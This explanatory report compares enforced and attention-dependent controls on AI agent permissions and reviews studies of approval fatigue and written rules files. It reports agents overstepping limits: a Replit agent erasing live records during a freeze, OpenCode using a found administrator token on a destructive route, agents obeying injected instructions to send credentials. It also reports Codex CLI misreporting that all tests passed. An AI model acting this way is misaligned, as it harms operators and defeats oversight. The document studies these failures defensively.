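# Infrastructure-enforced and attention-dependent controls on AI agent permissions

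## What separates an enforced limit from a control that depends on attention?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling software tools, often over many steps. Businesses use agents to write and run code, file expenses and maintain computer systems. The access an agent needs to do this work also allows it to do the work wrongly, so people who deploy agents limit what those agents can do.

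An attention-dependent control works only if a person or a model notices the problem and judges it correctly at the time. Examples are a person clicking "approve", a written rule for the agent to follow, and a second model that reviews the first. With an infrastructure-enforced control, systems outside the model refuse an action regardless of what the model or the user believes about it. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, draws the same distinction between supervising what an agent does and restricting what it can do. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, calls attention-dependent control "approval" and infrastructure-enforced control "boundary".

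### The path of a tool call

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it runs in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a model that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. But the model only requests each action. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it emits a tool call, which is a structured request containing the name of a tool and some arguments. A program outside the model carries out the request and returns the result as more text for the model to read.

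That outside program belongs to the harness, which Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines as the runtime infrastructure that mediates between model output and external action. (Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for the instructions and guardrails a model operates under, which puts advice and code under one name.)

Take an agent whose job is to tidy a computing cluster that several engineers share. Its operator has one rule in mind: do not delete other people's workloads. Suppose the agent sets out to delete one anyway. The request passes through these places:

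1. The model writes a tool call that asks for a delete command. So far only text exists, and only training and instructions have had any influence on it.
2. The harness receives the call and checks it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the checks run in a fixed order, which Anthropic documents: hooks (small programs that the operator supplies), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and last a callback that can put the question to a person.
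3. If the call survives, the command runs as a process on some machine. The operating system determines which files and network addresses the process can reach. A sandbox, meaning an isolated environment that fixes those things in advance, sits here.
4. The command sends a request over the network, perhaps through a proxy, a program that can check, label or refuse whatever passes through it.
5. The cluster's server receives the request together with a credential, and either performs the deletion or returns an error.

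A control can sit at any of these points, but it governs only what passes that point. Harness rules apply to tool calls but not to the processes those calls start, so a rule that closes a directory to the agent's file-reading tool does not stop a shell command from opening the same files, according to UT Austin's slides. By contrast, Claude Code's built-in operating-system sandbox confines shell commands and everything they start, but the built-in file-reading tool runs outside it, according to guidance from the University of Vermont. Some actions bypass the operator's harness altogether. When a model provider runs a web search or code on its own servers, the operator's program usually sees the request only after it has finished, too late to refuse it.

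### One rule in five forms

An enforced limit, unlike a control that depends on attention, still holds if nobody is watching and the model is mistaken or hijacked. A mistaken model may misread the cluster, or it may take an overeager action, one meant to help the user that goes beyond what the user authorised. Hijacking usually happens by prompt injection, where someone plants text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. The operator of the tidying agent could express the rule about other people's workloads in at least five ways, which differ in whether the rule would still hold under these conditions.

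The easiest attention-dependent control to add is a written instruction in the agent's prompt or in a file it reads at the start. It works only if the instruction is in the model's context, the model recognises that a particular deletion falls under it, the model is right about who owns the workload, and nothing it has read since has persuaded it otherwise. Anthropic states in the Claude Code documentation that such instructions shape what the model tries but don't change what the harness allows. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit erased live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies during a code freeze that its user had ordered repeatedly. UT Austin's *Authorization you build* describes the problem as a freeze that existed only in words while the agent held real credentials.

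A permission prompt is a dialog that asks a person to allow or deny one action before it runs. For a prompt to stop the deletion here, the harness has to classify the deletion as something to ask about. The dialog has to show which workloads would be deleted, and it may not do so when the command names them by a pattern. The person then has to read the dialog, know whose workloads they are and answer correctly. If the operator has gone home, the harness waits and nothing is deleted. The prompt fails when somebody is there and approves without reading. That is the case to worry about, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of prompts. "Nobody is watching" therefore has to mean that nobody is paying attention. Claude Code also has a mode that denies every action that would otherwise trigger a prompt. In that mode the same rule no longer depends on anyone's attention,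 but the agent can't make legitimate deletions that a person would have approved.

The operator could instead use a model reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person. The reviewer does not get bored, but it must see the call with enough context to work out ownership, judge correctly, and resist the planted text that fooled the agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the basic objection that a gatekeeper that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit, and nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. The reviewer is itself a model that may be mistaken, though perhaps rarely, so it also fails the test.

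An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 tested all three of these controls at once. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The user was present and the instruction came from the user, so defences that compare an action with the user's intent had nothing to flag. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment work in such a case, namely file boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach and egress controls, which limit where data may go.

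The fourth form is a scoped credential, a key or token that permits only named operations on named resources. The operator gives the agent one that can delete workloads only in the operator's own namespace (a named partition of the cluster). This works only if the server checks the credential on every request, the namespaces match who owns what, and the agent can't find a stronger credential on the same machine. If these conditions hold, an attempt to delete a colleague's training job will fail even if the agent is convinced the job is worthless.

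The last form is a rate limit, a ceiling on how many actions the agent can take in a given period. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes one that a team at Anthropic built after a cleanup agent deleted workloads it should have left alone. It allows a fixed number of deletions per hour for each kind of resource and each namespace, and its override for human emergencies does not work inside an agent's session. A cap like this holds if every deletion reaches the counter and the agent cannot change the identity its deletions are counted under. It passes the test, but the operator wanted to prevent any deletion of other people's work, and the cap only limits the number of deletions, regardless of owner.

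That kind of slippage is common with enforced limits. *Agenra*, a 2026 design for a program that checks agents' tool calls against fixed rules, blocks a forbidden call even when the agent deliberately proposes it. But it cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy. If it looks up an address in a directory that an attacker has altered, it will correctly apply its rule to the wrong address. A wrong ownership label on the cluster would cause the same problem.

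### Who decides, and what makes the decision binding

Who makes a decision and what enforces it are separate questions. Dividing controls into people and models on one side and machinery on the other conflates them.

| Form of the rule | Who decides, and when | What makes the decision binding |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The agent, at each step | Nothing |
| Permission prompt | A person, at each prompt | The harness, which holds the call until an answer comes |
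| Model reviewer | A second model, at each call | The harness, which drops a blocked call |
| Credential without the right | Whoever issued it, beforehand | The cluster's server |
| Hourly cap | Whoever set the number, beforehand | The counter in front of the cluster |

The harness enforces the answer to a permission prompt, so if the person says no, the call does not run. But the person may answer carelessly, and enforcement can extend the effect of that mistake. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness normally saves the approval as a rule that applies to future sessions in the same repository for as long as it stays in the file.

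*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) classifies prompts that leave the decision to the user as deterministic enforcement, along with automatic checks that involve no AI. This is a fair description of what happens after the user answers, because the harness applies the answer and no prompt injection can make it treat a no as a yes. But whether other people's workloads on the cluster survive depends on which answer the user gives, so for the cluster's operator the prompt is a control that depends on attention.

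A model can also choose a limit that code then enforces. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper, describes a system called Progent in which a language model drafts and updates rules about tool names and arguments, and ordinary code checks each call against them. A solver, a program that works out the logical consequences of the rules, identifies any update that would widen the agent's privileges, and such an update needs approval. Similarly, a model could choose the scope of the tidying agent's credential before the job starts. The server would enforce that scope even if the model chose badly, but nothing the agent read later could loosen it.

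The two kinds of control differ largely in when someone exercises judgement. An enforced limit still rests on somebody's judgement, but that person made it before the agent met the misleading document or the confusing cluster state, when there was time to check it and perhaps ask a colleague. *Bounded Agents* (2026) builds this separation into its architecture. One component determines what policy permits, and another enforces the result at the gateway. The system treats all natural-language text as data, never as authorisation, whether it comes from a user, a retrieved document or another agent.

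A person's approval at the moment of action can also be much more specific than a click on a dialog. UT Austin's slides on authorisation describe an approval that covers one exact action, including its targets and values. The program computes a digest (a short fingerprint) of the proposal the person saw. Before executing, it checks that the digest still matches, that the approval has not expired or already been used, and that the facts the person relied on are still true. For the cluster, the operator would approve the deletion of eleven named workloads, and adding a twelfth would void the approval. These checks prevent the program from running something other than what the person approved, but they don't ensure that the person read the eleven names.

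### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Most of these ideas predate language models by decades. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information, two of which matter most for agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", which requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Their glossary also includes an early relative of the permission prompt called a "prescript", a rule to follow before access that leaves room for human judgement about whether the access is needed.

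*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) translates the two principles into tool permissions, constraints on arguments, user confirmations and sandboxes. The component that does the checking is traditionally called a reference monitor. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the computer-security writer Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor to agents. It must run on every access, be impossible to tamper with, and be small enough to verify. Language models do badly on the last criterion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats the model as an untrusted component and assumes nothing about its behaviour. The guarantees then depend on the policy, on the trusted parts working correctly, and on every action passing through the check.

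Checking every access is not enough by itself. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example. At the timesharing company Tymshare, a compiler had permission to write files in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and one user named it for the output. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the billing data.

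No check failed in this story. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on.

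An agent is often in the compiler's position. The tidying agent holds its operator's authority and reads tickets, logs and messages from everyone else. If a stranger's ticket asks for a workload's removal and the agent uses the operator's full token to do it, the server receives a valid request from someone entitled to make it. The workload is deleted even though complete mediation worked as designed. Least privilege would help here, by giving the agent a narrower credential for that task.

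### Likelihood and damage

Saltzer and Schroeder's main argument for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. Risk is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the damage it does, so controls can be roughly compared by which of the two they reduce. Anthropic uses the same two components and calls the second the blast radius, meaning the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the blast radius grows as agents become more capable and receive more access.

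Attention-dependent controls reduce the likelihood that an agent deletes something it should not. A written instruction makes attempts rarer, and a prompt or a reviewer makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Infrastructure-enforced controls limit the damage an attempt can do, mostly without changing how often attempts occur. The scoped credential prevents harm to other engineers but leaves the operator's own workloads exposed.

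Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand of an agent's cleanup runs goes wrong, and that a bad run tries to delete 500 workloads belonging to other people. The expected loss is 0.5 workloads per run. A reviewer who stops nine in ten bad runs reduces that to 0.05, but the worst case is still 500. A cap of 20 deletions an hour limits each bad run to 20 lost workloads, provided somebody stops the agent within the hour. Bad runs are just as common under the cap, but the expected loss falls to 0.02, or to 0.002 with both controls in place.

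Any estimate of the likelihood of failure is fragile because it depends on how many chances there are to fail. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 adaptive attempts. A low rate per attempt can therefore understate the risk for an agent that works with untrusted documents all day.

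The other is the phrase "within the hour". If the bad run goes unnoticed for a day, a cap of 20 an hour lets through 480 of the 500 deletions, and the expected loss is nearly as large as it was without the cap. An hourly cap limits how fast the damage happens, but the total still depends on how soon somebody notices. A budget cap, which limits the total money, tokens or actions an agent may use, avoids this problem, but an agent that reaches it stops doing useful work until someone raises it.

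## How well do people judge an agent's requests for approval?

Permission prompts reduce the risk of harm only to the extent that people refuse the requests they should. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company suspects that many users are clicking by reflex. This is usually called approval fatigue, a decline in attention as people answer more permission prompts. Anthropic saw it within weeks of launching Claude Code.

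### What an approval rate can show

A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading the prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were for something dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve all of them. Actual users refuse more often than either, presumably because they also turn down harmless commands that they don't want. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users have grown careless or that the agent has started to propose better commands.

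People also approve requests for different reasons. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants' decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and the environment it was running in. A developer who approves a file edit in a disposable test environment may be judging correctly, but the same approval can come from tiredness or time pressure. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are evidently willing to say no, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

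Designers of browsers and phones faced this problem earlier. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded 25.4 million browser warnings in ordinary use and found that people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, but at most 23% of warnings about malware and phishing. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and found that they heeded permission warnings much less by the end, though the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

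### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts by showing them a command they should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in an environment that existed only for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

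Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Their false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions a reviewer lets through, was 86.4%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

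At these rates, an approval prompt would prevent little of the loss caused by the cluster-tidying agent. In the earlier illustration, a person who catches 13.6% of bad runs would reduce the expected loss from 0.5 workloads per run to about 0.43.

The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people rather than the same person early and late in a session. Anthropic does not report whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, some of the decline could reflect differences between the testers who saw the command early and those who saw it late, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

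Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. That number matters because a reviewer who refuses 5% of all commands at random will catch about 5% of the dangerous ones without recognizing any of them as dangerous. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts overall. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, those who saw the dangerous command late in a session barely distinguished it from the harmless ones.

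Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since the announcement that reported it also made the company's own model reviewer the default on several paid plans. But at least one sceptic of the company's security claims finds the result persuasive. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that borrows Anthropic's title, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, and asks for independent confirmation only of the company's claims about prompt injection. The result describes typical reviewers, and Anthropic concedes in its earlier account of the model reviewer that someone who carefully approves every action by hand would arguably be worse off switching to it.

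A more serious doubt is that the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment by Schechter and colleagues in which people logged in to a bank and met a certificate warning. Of those using their own passwords, 36% clicked through, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were role-playing with fake passwords. In another experiment they describe, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Both reasons could also apply to Anthropic's testers. The 13.6% probably understates how careful developers are with their own code, though the testers may have been a little more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

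### What developers report about their own work

Many developers say they often approve agents' requests without close review even on real projects, where they have something at stake. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about how often they did this for each of seven types of action. Of the respondents, 64% often did so for at least one type. They were most careful with requests to read secrets or other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review, and least careful with requests for access to the internet, external programming interfaces and connected tools, at 36%.

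Respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were only slightly less likely than the others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%), and the gap could easily be chance. A code reviewer examines a finished change and can come back to it later, whereas someone approving an action has to predict, in the middle of other work, the effects of something that has not happened yet and may never appear in the code.

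Respondents who were aware of risks did not report closer review either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which they did because they suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types. This casts some doubt on the idea that developers would do much better than Anthropic's testers simply because the project was their own.

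Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely. Approval before risky actions was still the most common safeguard in the survey, reported by 63% of respondents. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so for the other 80%, a careless approval may leave no record that anyone checks.

These findings are all self-reported, and Wu and colleagues do not present their sample as representative. They recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and discarded about two-thirds of the submissions in quality checks. More importantly, approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, so the survey doesn't measure how many of the approvals were mistakes.

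### A game with 409,000 decisions

A much larger set of decisions points to better human judgement. The programmer Alex Wauters built a browser game in which the player approves or denies an agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyses more than 40,000 runs and about 409,000 decisions, or roughly ten decisions per run. The average player caught 66.3% of the threats, nearly five times the rate among Anthropic's testers. How often players missed a threat depended on its type:

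| Type of command | What it would do | Share of threats missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Delete a whole disk or open every file to everyone | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes | Plant a scheduled job or redirect a tool's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running foreign code | Contact an unknown server or install a lookalike package | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Read stored cloud credentials | 35.0% |

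Players were best at recognising commands that look destructive. They were about three times as likely to miss a command that read credentials, though stolen credentials can do as much damage as a deletion.

The command players missed most often ran a project script with an innocuous name. Such a command runs whatever the project's configuration defines under that name, which in this case sent a report to an outside server. Players approved the command 64.7% of the time, even though the game displayed the definition in the history just above the prompt. They missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out.

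Players also caught some threats by refusing too many commands. Although 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command to clear old build output 45% of the time, and one that pointed the package installer at a company's internal server 59% of the time. Such refusals raise the false positive rate (the share of harmless actions that a reviewer blocks) and make an agent less useful.

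The game's incentives were also odd. *Continue?*, the forum post that launched it, described it as a 60-second game (Wirbelwind, 2026), and an early player pointed out that denying everything as fast as possible earned a badge for being security-conscious. Somebody who played twice could recognise commands from the first run, since the game had only 37 threats. Wauters also cautions that players knew the game was testing them and that about 34% of the commands they saw were threats.

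### Why rare threats are harder to catch

Someone who answered fifty prompts in Anthropic's experiment saw one dangerous command, a rate of 2%. The rate in ordinary work is presumably much lower. People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Part of this is a sensible adjustment. Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, c the cost of refusing a harmless request, and L the loss from approving a dangerous one. A reviewer who wants to minimise the expected cost should refuse when

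P(what the prompt shows | dangerous) / P(what the prompt shows | harmless) > (1 − p)/p × c/L

The left side measures how strongly the prompt points to danger. Suppose L is a hundred times c. At the game's threat rate of 34%, the right side is about 0.02, so the player should refuse unless a command looks almost certainly innocent. That may be why players blocked so many safe commands. If one command in fifty were a threat, the right side would be about 0.5, and at one in a thousand it would be about 10. A careful person could therefore be right to refuse a suspicious command in the game but approve the same command at work, if threats are that rare there.

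This does not justify approving a clearly dangerous command on a machine that matters, because the evidence is strong and L is very large. But in Anthropic's study environment, L was close to zero for the tester, so the threshold was much higher.

The rest is due to failing attention. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, describes both parts. When threats are rare, people answer "nothing there" faster and more readily, and they look at fewer of the objects in each image. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

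The effect can be large. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, and notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and security officers. It is also hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one team tried seven methods, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. An operator who mixed fake dangerous commands in with real prompts might likewise find that people catch more dangerous commands but reject more safe ones.

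People also become less vigilant the longer they spend on the task. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that a trained and motivated analyst's ability to spot threats can start to decline in under 20 minutes. Attackers can exploit this by flooding analysts with harmless signals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar concern for agents. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to induce it.

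Low prevalence probably explains only part of the gap between the game and Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, so the fairest comparison is with the game's obviously destructive ones. Players missed 11.7% of those, while the testers missed 86.4% of the planted commands. If low prevalence quadrupled the players' miss rate, as it did in the baggage search, they would still miss only about 47%. The baggage search involved looking at images, though, so its result may not apply to reading commands.

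Much of the remaining difference may come from what people were doing at the time. Players only had to judge commands, they knew that some were malicious, and the game froze for a couple of seconds when they made a mistake. The testers had come to do coding work and had to answer each prompt before it could continue. Many of them also answered far more prompts than the ten or so in a typical run of the game. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

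Developers at work are closer to Anthropic's testers than to the game's players, because they rarely face threats and are focused on something else. They also have a real project at stake, which should raise their catch rate, but nobody has measured by how much. For clearly dangerous commands, the most reasonable guess seems to be a catch rate somewhat above 13.6% and well below the game's two-thirds. Developers should catch a smaller share of subtle ones.

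### Alert people who cannot judge

Many people could not judge a request even if they paid attention to it, though the discussion so far has assumed they could. Anthropic considers prompts workable in Claude Code only because its typical user is a developer who can read shell commands. It does not expect that skill of the office workers who use Claude Cowork, its agent for general knowledge work. An office worker can be fully alert and still have no basis for approving or rejecting a shell command that finds files by a pattern and deletes them. Fewer prompts would make these users less tired but would not help them understand the command.

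Describing each action in plain language removes that obstacle, but in one experiment people still approved many actions that went beyond the user's request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions overreached in this way. The 34 people who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Roughly a third of them let the assistant read private messages, look at bank transactions or permanently delete an old timesheet.

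Fatigue is unlikely to explain these approvals because the session was so short, and the prompts stated the recipient, data or amount involved. For a second group, a model approved eight of the routine actions, so seven of the ten prompts they saw were for overreaching actions. This group approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, so seeing fewer prompts and a higher share of bad ones did not make people stricter. Some of these approvals may not be errors. In the first group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, but participants may have approved actions because they seemed useful.

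Even an expert who reads a request in full may lack the information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. A short command that runs a script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself.

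One command in the game displayed the player's shell profile, a file of personal settings. Players approved it 45.9% of the time. The command leaks any secrets stored in the file, such as access keys, but is harmless if there are none. It is impossible to tell which is true from the command alone.

Some evidence suggests that better information helps. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of code changes, less often skipped close review when approving four of the riskier types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Diffs may help by giving people something concrete to check, but people who inspect them may simply be more careful, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

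## Do agents keep to limits that are only written down?

People who answer many permission prompts miss most of the dangerous ones, so it would help if the agent made fewer dangerous requests. The simplest way to reduce them is to tell the agent what not to do. Written instructions do change agents' behavior, but how much depends on the agent, the wording and the task.

### How a written limit reaches the model

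Written limits come from several sources. The company that builds a product writes a system prompt, which the harness places before every conversation. Programmers may keep a rules file with their code, under a name the harness looks for, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Users add their own limits in conversation, for instance by telling the agent to leave the live database alone.

A written limit is text in the model's context, alongside the task, the code, error messages and tool outputs. Developers train models to give an operator's or user's instructions more weight than a sentence on a web page, but that is a learned tendency. The model produces its next tool call from everything in the context at once, and no separate step compares the call with the limit. The model can therefore break a prohibition when the task seems to need the forbidden action, or when a later message seems to permit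 it.

Some written rules never reach the model. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou of open-source projects that publish rules for AI contributors. Without a reminder, agents opened the file containing those rules in 12 of 347 runs. The harness can avoid this problem by loading the file automatically. But in a long session, the harness may summarise earlier messages to save space, and the summary can leave out a limit the user typed at the start.

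### One rules file at four boundaries

Dhuri, an independent researcher, tested what a rules file does when an agent has a reason to cross a line, and deposited the hypotheses and analysis code with a research archive before the first run. Three coding agents took this part of the test: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Their permission prompts were off, and they could reach only their model provider and a mock service, so they could do no real harm. They met four boundaries:

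- The service refuses a request, and the documentation describes an older route, marked "do not use", that would complete the job.
- The agent's own token does not work, a more powerful one sits in a file the task does not need, and the documentation describes a destructive administrative route.
- Something the agent reads tells it to send its token to another address, which is a prompt injection.
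- A file recommends an invented software package for a job that needs no package.

Each agent faced five versions of each boundary under three conditions. It had either no rules file, a file of about 300 words with general coding standards and one rule about that boundary, or a neutral file of similar length with no checkable rules.

The plan also included a gate, a proxy that refuses a fixed list of requests without using a model. Dhuri meant to run the no-file and rules-file conditions with and without the gate, but an error in the run script left it on every time. At the first three boundaries, the results for those two conditions therefore show what agents attempted, not what would have succeeded without the gate. The table counts the runs, out of 15 per cell, in which an agent made the forbidden request or added the package.

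| Boundary | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | 1 (blocked) | 0 | 1 |
| Destructive route | 0 | 1 (blocked) | 3 (the service itself refused) |
| Planted instruction | 2 (blocked) | 1 (blocked) | 3 |
| Planted package, no gate | 0 | 0 | 1 |

OpenCode made all five blocked attempts and six of the seven forbidden requests that reached the service under the neutral file. Codex CLI made the seventh request and added the planted package. Claude Code did none of these things in any condition.

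It is unclear from these numbers whether the file helped. Agents made an attempt in three of 45 gated runs without it and two of 45 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. If the file halved the rate of attempts, a study would need several hundred runs per condition to detect the effect reliably. Dhuri therefore gives no verdict on any of the boundaries. The file did not obviously make agents more cautious either, since they asked a person before the destructive action in 8 of 15 runs with it and 11 of 15 without. The gate's perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because its list contained every request the experiment counted as forbidden.

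In one of the blocked runs, having the rules file in its context did not stop OpenCode from sending seven requests to the destructive route, one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file. After the gate had refused them all, OpenCode noted in its final message that the rules required a second operator's confirmation, which it did not have.

The best evidence that the rules file changed behaviour also comes from OpenCode. In all five runs without a file, and in four of five with the neutral file, OpenCode used the more powerful token it had found. The rules file forbade using credentials not given for the task. In the five runs with that file, no such token reached the service, although in one run OpenCode tried the administrator's token and the gate blocked it. Even if that attempt counts as a breach, breaches fell from five runs in five to one in five. The effect is large,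 but it comes from one agent and is one of many things the study measured, so the test needs repeating.

### The same words, read two ways

The rules file had a clearer effect on ordinary coding work, where it made one agent much worse. All four agents, now including Google's Gemini CLI, worked through small programming tasks, and Dhuri scored the results with hidden tests that the agents could not see. These are the average pass rates at the end of each task:

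| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

On matched tasks, the file lowered the pass rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 13.4). Excluding Codex CLI, the drop was 1.3 points, and the interval included zero.

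Codex CLI lost these points by following one part of the file strictly. The file required agents to make certain operations safe to repeat by having the caller send a unique key with each request. It also required them to implement exactly what the task asked and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex CLI required a key for operations where the task had not asked for one, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent a key. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written itself had passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests had.

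Dhuri had not planned this clash between rules and accepts that Codex CLI's reading is defensible. The loss came from 6 of 12 small repositories, each run once, so its size is very uncertain (the interval runs from 11 to 53 points). A better-worded file might have caused no loss. Codex CLI arguably took the rules more seriously than the other agents did, so it would be wrong to call this disobedience. But someone who writes a rule cannot tell from the text which reading a particular agent will choose. The file also could not make up for the loss by preventing bugs, because the agents introduced no real bugs of the kinds the study checked for, with or without it.

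Agents can also keep following a written rule after it has gone out of date. In a study by Xu and Wu that Dhuri describes, Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an outdated instruction file rather than the actual code in about 90% of choices. Adding one sentence to the file raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Dhuri concludes that the rules file acted as advice, and recommends that teams use it to tell agents what they want, enforce boundaries with a control such as a gate, and leave permission prompts on. The recommendation is sensible, but the boundary data don't fully support the paper's title, because the runs that would have shown whether a file alone keeps agents from crossing boundaries are missing. The same wording barely affected three agents but lowered the fourth's score by a third, and this variation is better evidence that a rules file can't serve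 as a reliable limit.

### What a rule that works 80% of the time is worth

Malhotra, the Anthropic engineer who described the hourly cap on deletions, estimates that an instruction in a context file works about 80% of the time. His example comes from an agent his team used to investigate failed software jobs. One morning it opened dozens of separate investigations into a single infrastructure fault, so the team added an instruction to look for a shared cause first.

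This is one practitioner's experience, not a measurement. An agent that misses this guidance only wastes some effort, so the experience may not carry over to prohibitions that stand in the way of a task. Dhuri cites ContextCov, a system that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Its developers measured 67% compliance when agents received the rules only in the prompt, and 88.3% with the checks.

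An 80% rule looks much weaker over repeated use. If each occasion is independent of the others, the chance of getting through ten of them without a breach is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. For a 90% chance of ten clean occasions, the rule would have to work about 99% of the time on each.

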